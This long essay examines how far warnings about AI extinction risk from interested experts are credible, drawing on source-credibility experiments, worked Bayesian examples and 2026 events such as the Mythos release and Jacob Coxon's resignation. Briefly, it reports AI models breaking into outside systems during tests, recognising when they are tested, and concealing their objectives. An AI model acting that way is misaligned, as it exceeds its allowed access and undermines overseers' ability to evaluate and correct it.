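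Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define the two parts more exactly. A source's expertise is how closely people think its reports track the truth, and its bias is how far they expect those reports to miss in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is more useful than an unbiased one whose readings jump about at random, because its owner can subtract two kilos. An interested expert can likewise be more informative than an impartial amateur, as long as listeners know which way the expert's interests skew the reports and roughly by how much. Listeners disagree even about the direction of the bias when the expert works in AI.

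### Trusted and distrusted speakers

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students read an article attributed to a source that most of them trusted, and others read the same article attributed to one that most of them didn't. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had. Five days earlier, the students had given their opinions on the same topics in what looked like an unrelated survey.

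The main analysis covers 61 students and 244 readings. After reading an article from a trusted source, a net 23.0% of students changed their opinion in its direction (those who moved towards it minus those who moved away), compared with 6.6% for distrusted sources. Students answered 84% of factual questions correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones, so they learned the arguments from Pravda about equally well but were less willing to accept them.

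Four weeks later the gap had vanished, with the net change since the first survey down to about 12% for trusted sources and up to about 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students still remembered the content but no longer thought of the source when they gave their opinion. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and later experiments have found it only under fairly specific conditions. Hovland and Weiss didn't expect it where people always think of a claim and its source together. Headlines about AI extinction often begin with the researcher's employer, so distrust of an AI company may affect readers' opinions for longer than distrust of Pravda affected the students' opinions.

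The averages also combine topics with very different results. On submarines, Oppenheimer produced a net change of 36% and Pravda none. On whether television would close cinemas, a film-gossip columnist changed slightly more minds than Fortune magazine did. Each source had only about 30 readings per topic, so some of this variation is probably due to chance. Because the experiment had no neutral source, it can't show whether the trusted names increased persuasion or the distrusted ones reduced it.

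Other experiments found that credibility matters more to some listeners than to others. In Chaiken (1980), people with a personal stake in the topic responded to the number of arguments and paid little attention to how likable the speaker was. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible speaker could be more persuasive than a less credible one, equally persuasive or less so, depending partly on what the listener already thought. One explanation is that people who already agree work harder to think of supporting arguments when the speaker seems unlikely to win the case alone.

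### Arguing against one's own interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview in which either a habitual criminal or a respected official argued for stronger or weaker courts. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the experiment to illustrate that people are more likely to trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

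A 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken showed that listeners can suspect two distinct kinds of bias. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how participants read about a small town where the main industry polluted a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the environment, even at some risk to the company's finances. Some participants learned that the lawyer had previously worked with either environmental or industrial interests. Participants also learned whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

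The speech was more persuasive when it went against what the lawyer's background or audience would suggest. Participants thought that a lawyer with an environmental background was sincere, but that his background had given him a one-sided picture of the facts. The experimenters called this a knowledge bias. A lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear seemed insincere, which they called a reporting bias.

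Both suspicions arise with warnings about AI. A safety researcher who has spent ten years among people who fear AI may believe an exaggerated estimate, and a chief executive who needs investors may state an estimate he doesn't believe. Proving that a speaker is sincere removes only the suspicion of reporting bias.

To explain these results, Wood proposed that listeners look for the cause of a statement. If the speaker's interests don't explain it, they conclude that the facts probably do. But she also proposed that when a claim is very far from what listeners already believe, they may refuse to accept the facts as its cause and look for some other motive. Earlier experiments had also not always found that arguing against one's interest helps. For many people, "AI could kill everyone" is very far from what they believe, so if a former employee says it, they may sooner decide that the employee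 wants attention than that the claim is true.

### How strong is an interested warning as evidence?

These experiments describe how listeners react to a speaker's interests, which may not be how they should. For that it helps to treat the warning as a piece of evidence. Consider a listener who gives the danger a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a warning from an expert with no interest in the matter. The listener thinks this expert would warn with an 80% chance if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 9 and the probability becomes

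4 / (4 + 9) ≈ 0.31,

or about 31%.

Now let the expert work for a company that profits from alarm. The chance of a warning if the danger is real is still 80%, but the company's interest raises the chance of a warning without any danger to 70%. The probability after the warning is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.71 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%. The warning has lost nearly all its force, but the listener still has no reason to go below 10%. A warning would count against the danger only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger was absent, and a wish for profit doesn't normally have that effect. People who say "they would say that anyway" are entitled to ignore a warning. They often go on to treat it as a sign that the danger is fake, and that step needs a separate argument.

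The same calculation works for silence and for speakers with the opposite interests. In each row of the table, the listener starts at 10%.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no interest either way | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Profits from alarm | 80% | 70% | 11% | 7% |
| Profits from reassurance | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |
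| Warns regardless | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The third row is like the case of the criminal who argued for stronger courts. A warning from somebody who would almost never warn without cause is strong evidence, although their usual silence is weak evidence. The numbers are invented, and a listener who put the last two chances in that row at 20% and 10% would raise their estimate only to about 18%.

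Usually the listener isn't sure which kind of speaker they are hearing. If the listener thinks an expert is equally likely to be disinterested or to be after profit, the chance of a warning when there is no danger is the average of 20% and 70%, or 45%. The probability of danger after a warning is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.45), or about 16%. That is below the halfway point between 31% and 11% because people after profit warn more often, so a warning raises the probability that the speaker is one of them from 50% to 73%.

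It would take more than ten independent warnings from people who profit from alarm to match one from the disinterested expert ((8/7)^10 ≈ 3.8). People who work for the same company and read the same internal reports are far from independent. The Macmillan textbook describes a related finding that, on factual questions, people gain more confidence when the person who agrees with them is unlike them and so presumably doesn't share their sources of error.

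All of this applies to warnings that listeners have to take on trust. If a company publishes a test and outsiders repeat it, the company's motive for publishing hardly matters.

### Costly signals

Speakers can answer suspicion about their motives with a costly signal, an act that supports a claim because it would be a large sacrifice for someone who didn't believe it. Leaving a well-paid job can be such a sacrifice, but an executive gives up almost nothing by signing a one-sentence statement about extinction, so signing does little to distinguish believers from everyone else.

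Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so the refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he said. Jacob Coxon gave up equity on leaving Anthropic in 2026.

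Resigning to give a warning is stronger evidence of sincerity when someone who doesn't believe the warning would lose more by it than someone who does. A researcher who has already made a fortune loses little by resigning, and one who leaves to write a book or raise money for a nonprofit may recover some of the loss. Audiences can also reward warnings with status, which is hard to value in money.

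Even a great sacrifice shows only that a speaker is sincere. If the earlier listener, who thinks an expert is equally likely to be disinterested or after profit, sees the expert make a sacrifice that disinterested experts are ten times as likely to make as profit-seeking ones, the listener should become about 91% sure that this expert is disinterested. The expert's warning should then raise the probability of danger to 27% instead of 16%. No sacrifice could raise it above 31%, the figure for an expert who is certainly disinterested, because honest experts also give false alarms. In the river experiment's terms, a sacrifice can clear a speaker of reporting bias but not of knowledge bias, because someone with a knowledge bias would make it just as willingly.

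### Does danger advertise power?

Critics suspect AI companies of several different things, which people tend to lump together as "hype" or "fearmongering". One is playing up a product's dangers to make it sound powerful. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom from AI and people who predict utopia both exaggerate what the technology can do, and that both help to sell it. Sam Altman has made the accusation against a competitor, as the Mythos case below shows.

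*Beyond the AI Hype*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, found no shared meaning for the word "hype". Some scholars use it for claims about AI that lack rigorous support, and others for any collective mood of anticipation. A well-supported warning could easily create such a mood and raise a company's value, so evidence that a warning was good for business isn't evidence that it was unsupported.

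One common reply is that the fear is older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". So marketing departments didn't invent the idea, but a company can still use an old and sincere idea to sell something. Altman joked in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

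If alarm helps sell AI, the companies that sell the most should be raising it, but mostly they haven't. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Altman's record is also roughly the opposite of what we would expect if warnings were marketing. He warned most bluntly when he had nothing to sell, and in November 2023, when ChatGPT was a great success, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. A cynic could still say that Altman used fear to attract early money and engineers, then dropped it when it might put off customers. Dario Amodei's record fits the marketing theory better, because he published his long warning in January 2026, when Anthropic was already a very large business.

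The kind of danger a company describes also matters. A business might well pay more for a model after hearing that it finds security flaws better than most experts. It is harder to see who would pay more after hearing that the model might disobey its owner and kill everyone. Investors might, if they heard only that the technology was enormously powerful. Fear may reduce sales to ordinary customers. Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping* argues that successful technology brands have led with wonder, and cites a March 2026 poll in which 57% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

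So the marketing argument is fairly strong against claims about impressive abilities and much weaker against claims about losing control.

### Does fear shut out competitors?

Another suspicion is that companies warn about AI because they want the regulation that fear would bring. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and now invests in AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when regulation is shaped to serve the firms it is meant to govern. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said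 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it". Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said he had never claimed that only Anthropic should build AI.

The economic reasoning behind the suspicion is sound. If a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million pays half. The large company could therefore support a rule that costs it money and still benefit overall.

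Companies' responses to two California bills give little sign that they have tried to use regulation to crush small competitors. Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, would have required safety precautions for models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that excluded nearly every start-up. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed a successor, Senate Bill 53. When Sacks attacked the company, Amodei pointed out that this law exempts businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

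That answers the crudest version of the charge, but Ng's version is harder to dismiss because he was worried about open-source AI, which small companies use without training it themselves. A law that makes Meta more reluctant to give its models away could hurt thousands of start-ups that the law doesn't apply to. Companies can also call for regulation while opposing specific rules. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and the following month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. This looks more like an ordinary preference for rules a company can accept than a campaign to be regulated, though a company that hoped to write the rules could behave the same way.

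Many AI companies have fought regulation, but those that fought hardest are mostly not the ones that talk about extinction. Their lobbying is therefore weak evidence about the motives of Anthropic, which has supported several rules and says the danger requires them. Defenders sometimes overlook this difference when they argue that AI companies can't be seeking regulation. A company might support safety laws because it fears its technology or because it wants to burden its competitors, so its support alone isn't enough to identify its motive. The details of the laws are better evidence, especially who has to comply and whether the rules slow down the company that asked for them.

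### Does extinction draw attention from present harms?

In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics team, and the four had written a well-known paper on the risks of large language models. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored "the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today", including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they train their models and to hold the companies responsible for the results.

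Unlike the others, this argument is mainly about the effects of a warning. It could be correct even if every speaker were sincere and the danger were real, since a true warning can draw attention away from other subjects. It therefore isn't evidence about how likely an AI takeover is. Gebru and Bender have separate reasons for doubting that a takeover is likely, chiefly that they don't think language models understand anything.

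Experiments on members of the public have so far found little sign that warnings about takeover crowd out attention to present harms. Politicians and funders might react differently, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. A company facing complaints about discrimination or copyright might also prefer to discuss future risks. But outside testing, whistleblower protection, legal liability and the disclosure that the four critics demand would help people worried about biased hiring software as well as people worried about takeover.

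### People with other interests

Another reply is that many people who warn about AI don't sell it. Bengio has spent his career mostly at a university, and Hinton had left Google by the time he became famous for his warnings. Those two and Ilya Sutskever are among the most cited scientists in the field. People without shares can still have other interests, since a scientist may enjoy being a public figure and a nonprofit that works on extinction risk needs donors who believe the risk is real. But those interests differ from Anthropic's, so the accusation of marketing doesn't apply to these people.

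Dismissing the danger can also be profitable. Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI, and a serious slowdown would cost it a lot of money. In a New Yorker profile in November 2023, Huang said AI was no different from how microwaves work, and that he had never worried about it. Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 hoping to talk him out of his public warnings, partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Investors in start-ups, including Ng and Sacks, also have reasons to oppose strict rules.

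A listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason. If Huang had a 90% chance of reassuring the public when AI is safe and an 80% chance when it isn't, his reassurance should lower a listener's estimate of the probability that AI is unsafe from 10% to only about 9%.

Excluding everyone with a commercial interest makes the argument calmer but doesn't settle it. Hinton and Bengio would still be worried, and Narayanan and Kapoor at Princeton would still think that nobody can justify a probability estimate. The 5% median in the AI Impacts survey came from thousands of researchers who answered anonymously, most of whom had no product to promote. These people disagree because they expect different things from the technology and from governments, and knowing who pays them does little to resolve that disagreement.

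### The Mythos dispute

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and said it would not release it to the public. According to *Anthropic's Mythos Warning Was Both Responsible* (Low, 2026), a collection of reporting from CNBC and The Guardian, the company said Mythos had found thousands of flaws that had no fix, including some in every major browser and operating system. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their software first.

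Critics could easily question Anthropic's motives, because it was a private company with a share sale expected when it said its product was too powerful to sell. A Guardian columnist wrote that nothing creates desire like withholding something, and compared Anthropic with Apple. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Fast Company Middle East notes that OpenAI released its own security tool not long afterwards and restricted access to that too. Both companies may have built something dangerous, or Altman may have decided that restricting access helps sales. Either way, his conduct is hard to reconcile with a belief that the restriction was pointless.

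Some of the criticism was technical. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert, thought Anthropic was right to take the model seriously, but that the count of thousands of flaws meant less for real-world security than it seemed, because many flaws are of little use to an attacker. The security company AISLE reported that small, freely available models could spot several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when shown the relevant passages of code. That was a fair challenge to the idea that only Mythos could find such flaws, although finding a flaw in a passage someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in an entire program.

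The critics also had a precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a senior researcher, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of the risk of misuse. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks harmless. OpenAI later kept its video generator Sora from the public for months, and Sora did not destroy Hollywood. The Guardian columnist expected people to move on from Mythos in the same way.

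A company's past false alarms are evidence that it tends to warn when there is little danger. This raises the second number in the likelihood ratio and makes its next warning weaker evidence of danger. But past false alarms can't show that a new model is as harmless as the old one. GPT-2 wrote paragraphs that wandered off the subject, while Mythos found faults in software that professionals had checked for years.

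Outsiders soon tested some of the claims. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the institute couldn't say how Mythos would do against a well-protected one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 security flaws that Mythos had found. It said a top human expert could have found any of them, and it was optimistic that defenders would benefit most in the end.

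This is much better evidence than the announcement was. A sceptic might have begun by giving Anthropic's main claim, that Mythos was a large advance with serious potential for misuse, a 50% chance. If Anthropic was 90% likely to make such an announcement if the claim were true and 60% likely if it were exaggerated, the announcement alone should have raised the sceptic's estimate to 60%. If results like the institute's were 80% likely if the claim were true and 10% likely otherwise, they should then have raised the estimate to about 92%. The tests count for more because neither the institute nor Mozilla had much to gain from making Mythos look dangerous, though Mozilla was working with Anthropic at the time.

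In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to paying customers at twice the price of its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.8. Low's collection treats the original warning as both responsible and clever marketing, which seems right. Someone who suspected that the scarcity was a sales technique could cite the price and the share sale. But the June release doesn't show that an unrestricted release in April would have been safe, because the public version blocks responses in high-risk areas of cybersecurity and biology, and the companies in Project Glasswing had had two months to make repairs.

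The restriction is only modest evidence that Anthropic believed its warning, because a firm that cared only about money might have made the same choice. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, but it got enormous publicity and kept some of the world's largest companies as users. The case for believing the warning therefore rests almost entirely on the tests, which support a claim about what Mythos could do when people directed it. A forecast of AI takeover depends on the separate question of whether such a model would ever act against the people directing it.

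## What happened when Anthropic researchers warned of extinction in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

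People were already nervous about AI that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test, one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had also got into outside systems during evaluations.

Coxon's announcement was the first of seven posts. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand them but are "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). In other posts, which paddo quotes at length in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon alleged that executives "express fear privately" and choose milder words for the press. He thought the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The Next Web's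 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes his complaint as the inadequacy of the companies' safety work to the pressure they are under; he didn't claim that the work was fake.

Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic as its head of alignment science, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks also gave his impression, not based on a survey, that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly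 accurate". At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution", and two safety staff members said they also thought the labs should slow down.

In its official reply, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also said it supported a lawful way for companies to agree on how fast to release powerful models. This did not contradict Hubinger, since a company can have the best safeguards in its industry and still have no plan for superintelligence.

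### Politicians and the press

Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders was already working on the bill before Coxon resigned, but the episode gave it publicity. He also invited senators to a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

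In Britain, a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models, and Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Jones wrote to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, among others, that opinions ranged from fear of "the end of humanity" to suspicion of "marketing hype", and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in." But if the warnings are hype, the obvious remedy is to enforce the rules on what companies may tell investors, and a treaty on superintelligence would be a strange response. Britain's Cabinet Office said that no country could tackle the risks alone, but did not commit to a treaty.

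Some journalists thought the warning offered too little advice. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon didn't tell people what to do. Coxon did suggest a temporary ban and urge other researchers to speak up, but neither suggestion is much help to readers who don't work in a lab or a legislature.

Others worried that the claim changed as people repeated it. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that dropping "could" from Coxon's "could kill us all by the end of the decade" turns it into a prediction with a date. Even if dangerous AI existed by 2030, somebody would have to deploy it and it would have to defeat the safeguards before it could kill anyone. Coxon himself encouraged the stronger reading when he told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in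 five years, although he still said "might".

### Marketing, blunder or candour?

Many people wondered why anyone at Anthropic would make such warnings at that time. The company had filed confidentially for a share offering in June, and the press expected it to list that autumn at a value approaching $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or a "calculated dose of fear marketing".

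The warning can't have been both advertising and a gaffe, and neither description fits very well. Admitting that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence is poor advertising. "Gaffe" better captures the effect on Anthropic's lawyers, who had to describe the company's risks to investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor". But calling the warning a gaffe assumes that Hubinger was trying to help the share sale and misjudged it. He may just have seen a colleague accused of exaggerating and said what he thought.

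Coxon's critics found signs of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers this "opportunistic media coordination" and doubts that anyone involved expected such a reaction. Planning of this sort shows that Coxon wanted attention, but someone who sincerely believed that his employer was endangering everyone would want it too. It's hard to see how the newspaper interview counts against him.

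Others attacked Coxon personally. One thread called him a Democratic operative. Gary Marcus, who dismissed the forecast of extinction by 2030 as absurd, defended Coxon because he saw no real evidence for that accusation. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote in a reply, reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), that he was surprised Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon said he had been in the job for four months, and he had worked at OpenAI for more than two years before that.

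### What the lost equity shows

Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in *Scoop*. He kept his OpenAI equity.

The timing of his resignation is fairly good evidence that he was not trying to raise Anthropic's share price. Someone doing that would have waited until November and then resigned with his shares. It is harder to judge how much losing the shares shows about his sincerity, because he has not said what they were worth, and a researcher with valuable OpenAI equity and good job prospects may not miss them much. He also became famous overnight, and some people would give up money for that.

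Coxon's OpenAI equity gives him a financial interest, but it's unclear which way it would bias him. Bad publicity for Anthropic could help OpenAI, yet he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. A ban on improving models would presumably make OpenAI's shares less valuable, in which case he was arguing against his own interest. If he expected no ban and thought alarm would make investors keener, the shares would give him a reason to exaggerate. This is possible, but he would have had to be rather calculating.

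Coxon could be sincere and still be wrong. Some of his claims were testimony about things he had seen, such as what colleagues believed, and that models recognising when they are being tested was now "just a daily fact". Others were forecasts, and a job in pretraining gives no special knowledge of whether superintelligence would kill people. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the race to eventually force companies to cut corners. So "gambling with our lives" was his judgement about where the race was heading, not a report of a particular act of negligence.

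Hubinger, Marks and Benton strengthened the testimony a great deal. After their replies, it was hard to deny that a substantial group at Anthropic really did fear extinction. How much that should change anyone's estimate of the danger is a different matter. Suppose a listener starts at 10%, and thinks there is a 90% chance that Anthropic's safety staff would be this worried if the danger were real. If it weren't, the listener still sees a 60% chance that they would be, because the company attracts people who fear AI. Learning for certain that they are worried then raises the listener's estimate to

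(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14,

or 14%. Lambert would probably put the 60% higher. He thinks Coxon is honest and that many lab employees share his views, but says that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. He also concedes that they have often been right about AI's progress when he was not. Someone who gives more weight to that record would choose a lower number and end up more alarmed.

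### Why do they keep building it?

The computer scientist Cal Newport was angry that Anthropic's researchers could warn of extinction and carry on working. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he compares them to people building a weapon of mass destruction that they will probably set off by accident, and accuses them of having no interest in stopping.

Newport thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model. Millions of programmers use agents without incident. The ones that worry him have hacking tools, a model with its usual restrictions removed, few checks on their actions, and permission to run for days without supervision. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could immediately stop developing these with "essentially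 zero impact" on their projected revenue. Because they haven't, he guesses that they are following an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

This proposal would have prevented some of the summer's break-ins. It wouldn't address Hubinger's main fear, which is about much more capable systems built with AI's help. Newport doesn't share that fear, because he doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent. If he is right, the companies can give up the dangerous agents and keep nearly everything their customers want. Otherwise, other companies' agents could become superintelligent first, which is the reason insiders give for continuing.

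Marks attributed the decision to keep building to commercial pressure and to fear of "less responsible" competitors. Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's fuller answer on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits, such as cures for diseases, or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. Anthropic therefore tries to succeed commercially while being careful, so that its competitors have to be careful too. Pachocki has offered another reason, that researchers may need more powerful AI to work out how to make later AI safe.

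The argument about competitors can be valid, but it depends on how the company's own presence affects the race. Suppose Anthropic's staff think the risk of catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic in the race and 12% if less careful companies race without it. Staying then lowers the risk. But Anthropic also makes its competitors hurry. If they would slow down enough without it to cut the 12% to 9%, Anthropic should leave. Nobody knows the real numbers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and it is harder for a company in front to claim that others set the pace. Staff at several companies can also each believe that theirs is the responsible one, and most of them must be wrong.

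Amodei's essay changed his position in one respect, in that he now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety research could keep up. He thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed (James, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Agree With Anthropic Boss*, 2026). The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In a television interview the same day, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, and CBS News took the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) from that remark.

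The blogger paddo objected that Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the danger but not his remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Karpf welcomed the admission that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but didn't want the industry to police itself. Both objections concern who should decide how fast to go. Someone could agree with them and still think Amodei is right about the danger, and even someone who thinks he is wrong about it could welcome the regulation.

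### Why did this warning spread?

More senior people had given similar warnings before, including Hinton in 2023. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". The table compares their audiences, using figures from Lichtenberg and paddo.

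| Warning | Recorded reach |
|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | Worldwide news coverage, with no comparable count |
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million views |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million views |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 signatures, with no count of views |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million views by 13 September |

Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. One person can view a post several times, so the report that he reached more than 100 million people overnight is probably too high. People reposted it 164,000 times, or about once for every 1,000 views, compared with roughly once for every 200 views of Sharma's post. People who normally follow AI share such posts more readily, so a lower rate would be expected if X and the news media spread Coxon's post far beyond that group.

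Paddo thinks the post spread because current staff confirmed it. When Leike resigned, nobody senior at OpenAI publicly agreed with him, whereas Hubinger endorsed Coxon's post and gave a number. Zvi Mowshowitz called the result a preference cascade, in which people start to voice an opinion they had kept private once others do. This explanation fits the news coverage, which often led with Hubinger. But he replied so soon after Coxon posted that the totals can't show how far the post would have spread without him. The July letter also had the support of Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, who are at least as senior as Hubinger, although its request for tools to pace AI development was much less memorable than the phrase "kill all humans".

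Lichtenberg emphasises the public's mood. Americans had been evenly split among support, opposition and indifference towards new data centres, but by March 2026 most opposed them. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% opposed building them rapidly and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. People who already disliked AI companies would presumably be quicker to believe the worst of them. Hinton had no such audience in 2023, and Sharma resigned just as opinion was changing. This explanation also fits the July letter poorly, because data centres were already unpopular by then. Lambert gives more weight to the summer's hacking incidents and AI's new results in mathematics, which had persuaded people outside the industry that AI might concern them.

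The third explanation is that attention feeds on itself, as in Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade. Small and even accidental differences at the start can then have enormous effects. Suppose that 100,000 people see a post at first, and that each viewer brings in R further viewers on average, who do the same in turn. If R is below 1, the total audience is

100,000 × (1 + R + R² + …) = 100,000 / (1 − R).

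The post reaches 1 million people if R is 0.9 and 100 million if R is 0.999, so an 11% increase in how readily people pass it on multiplies its audience by a hundred. Real posts don't spread at a constant rate, but the example shows that Coxon's message need not have been much more persuasive than Sharma's to reach far more people. Hubinger's reply, the unpopularity of data centres or a well-timed newspaper interview could each have raised R by the last few per cent.

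All three explanations are probably partly right, but a single case isn't enough to tell how much each one matters. None of them makes the warning more likely to be true.

### What followed by December

Anthropic had to describe the danger to investors in its share prospectus, published on 26 October. The prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The prospectus also warns that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, because they are getting better at concealing their objectives. If AI caused a catastrophe, the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage.

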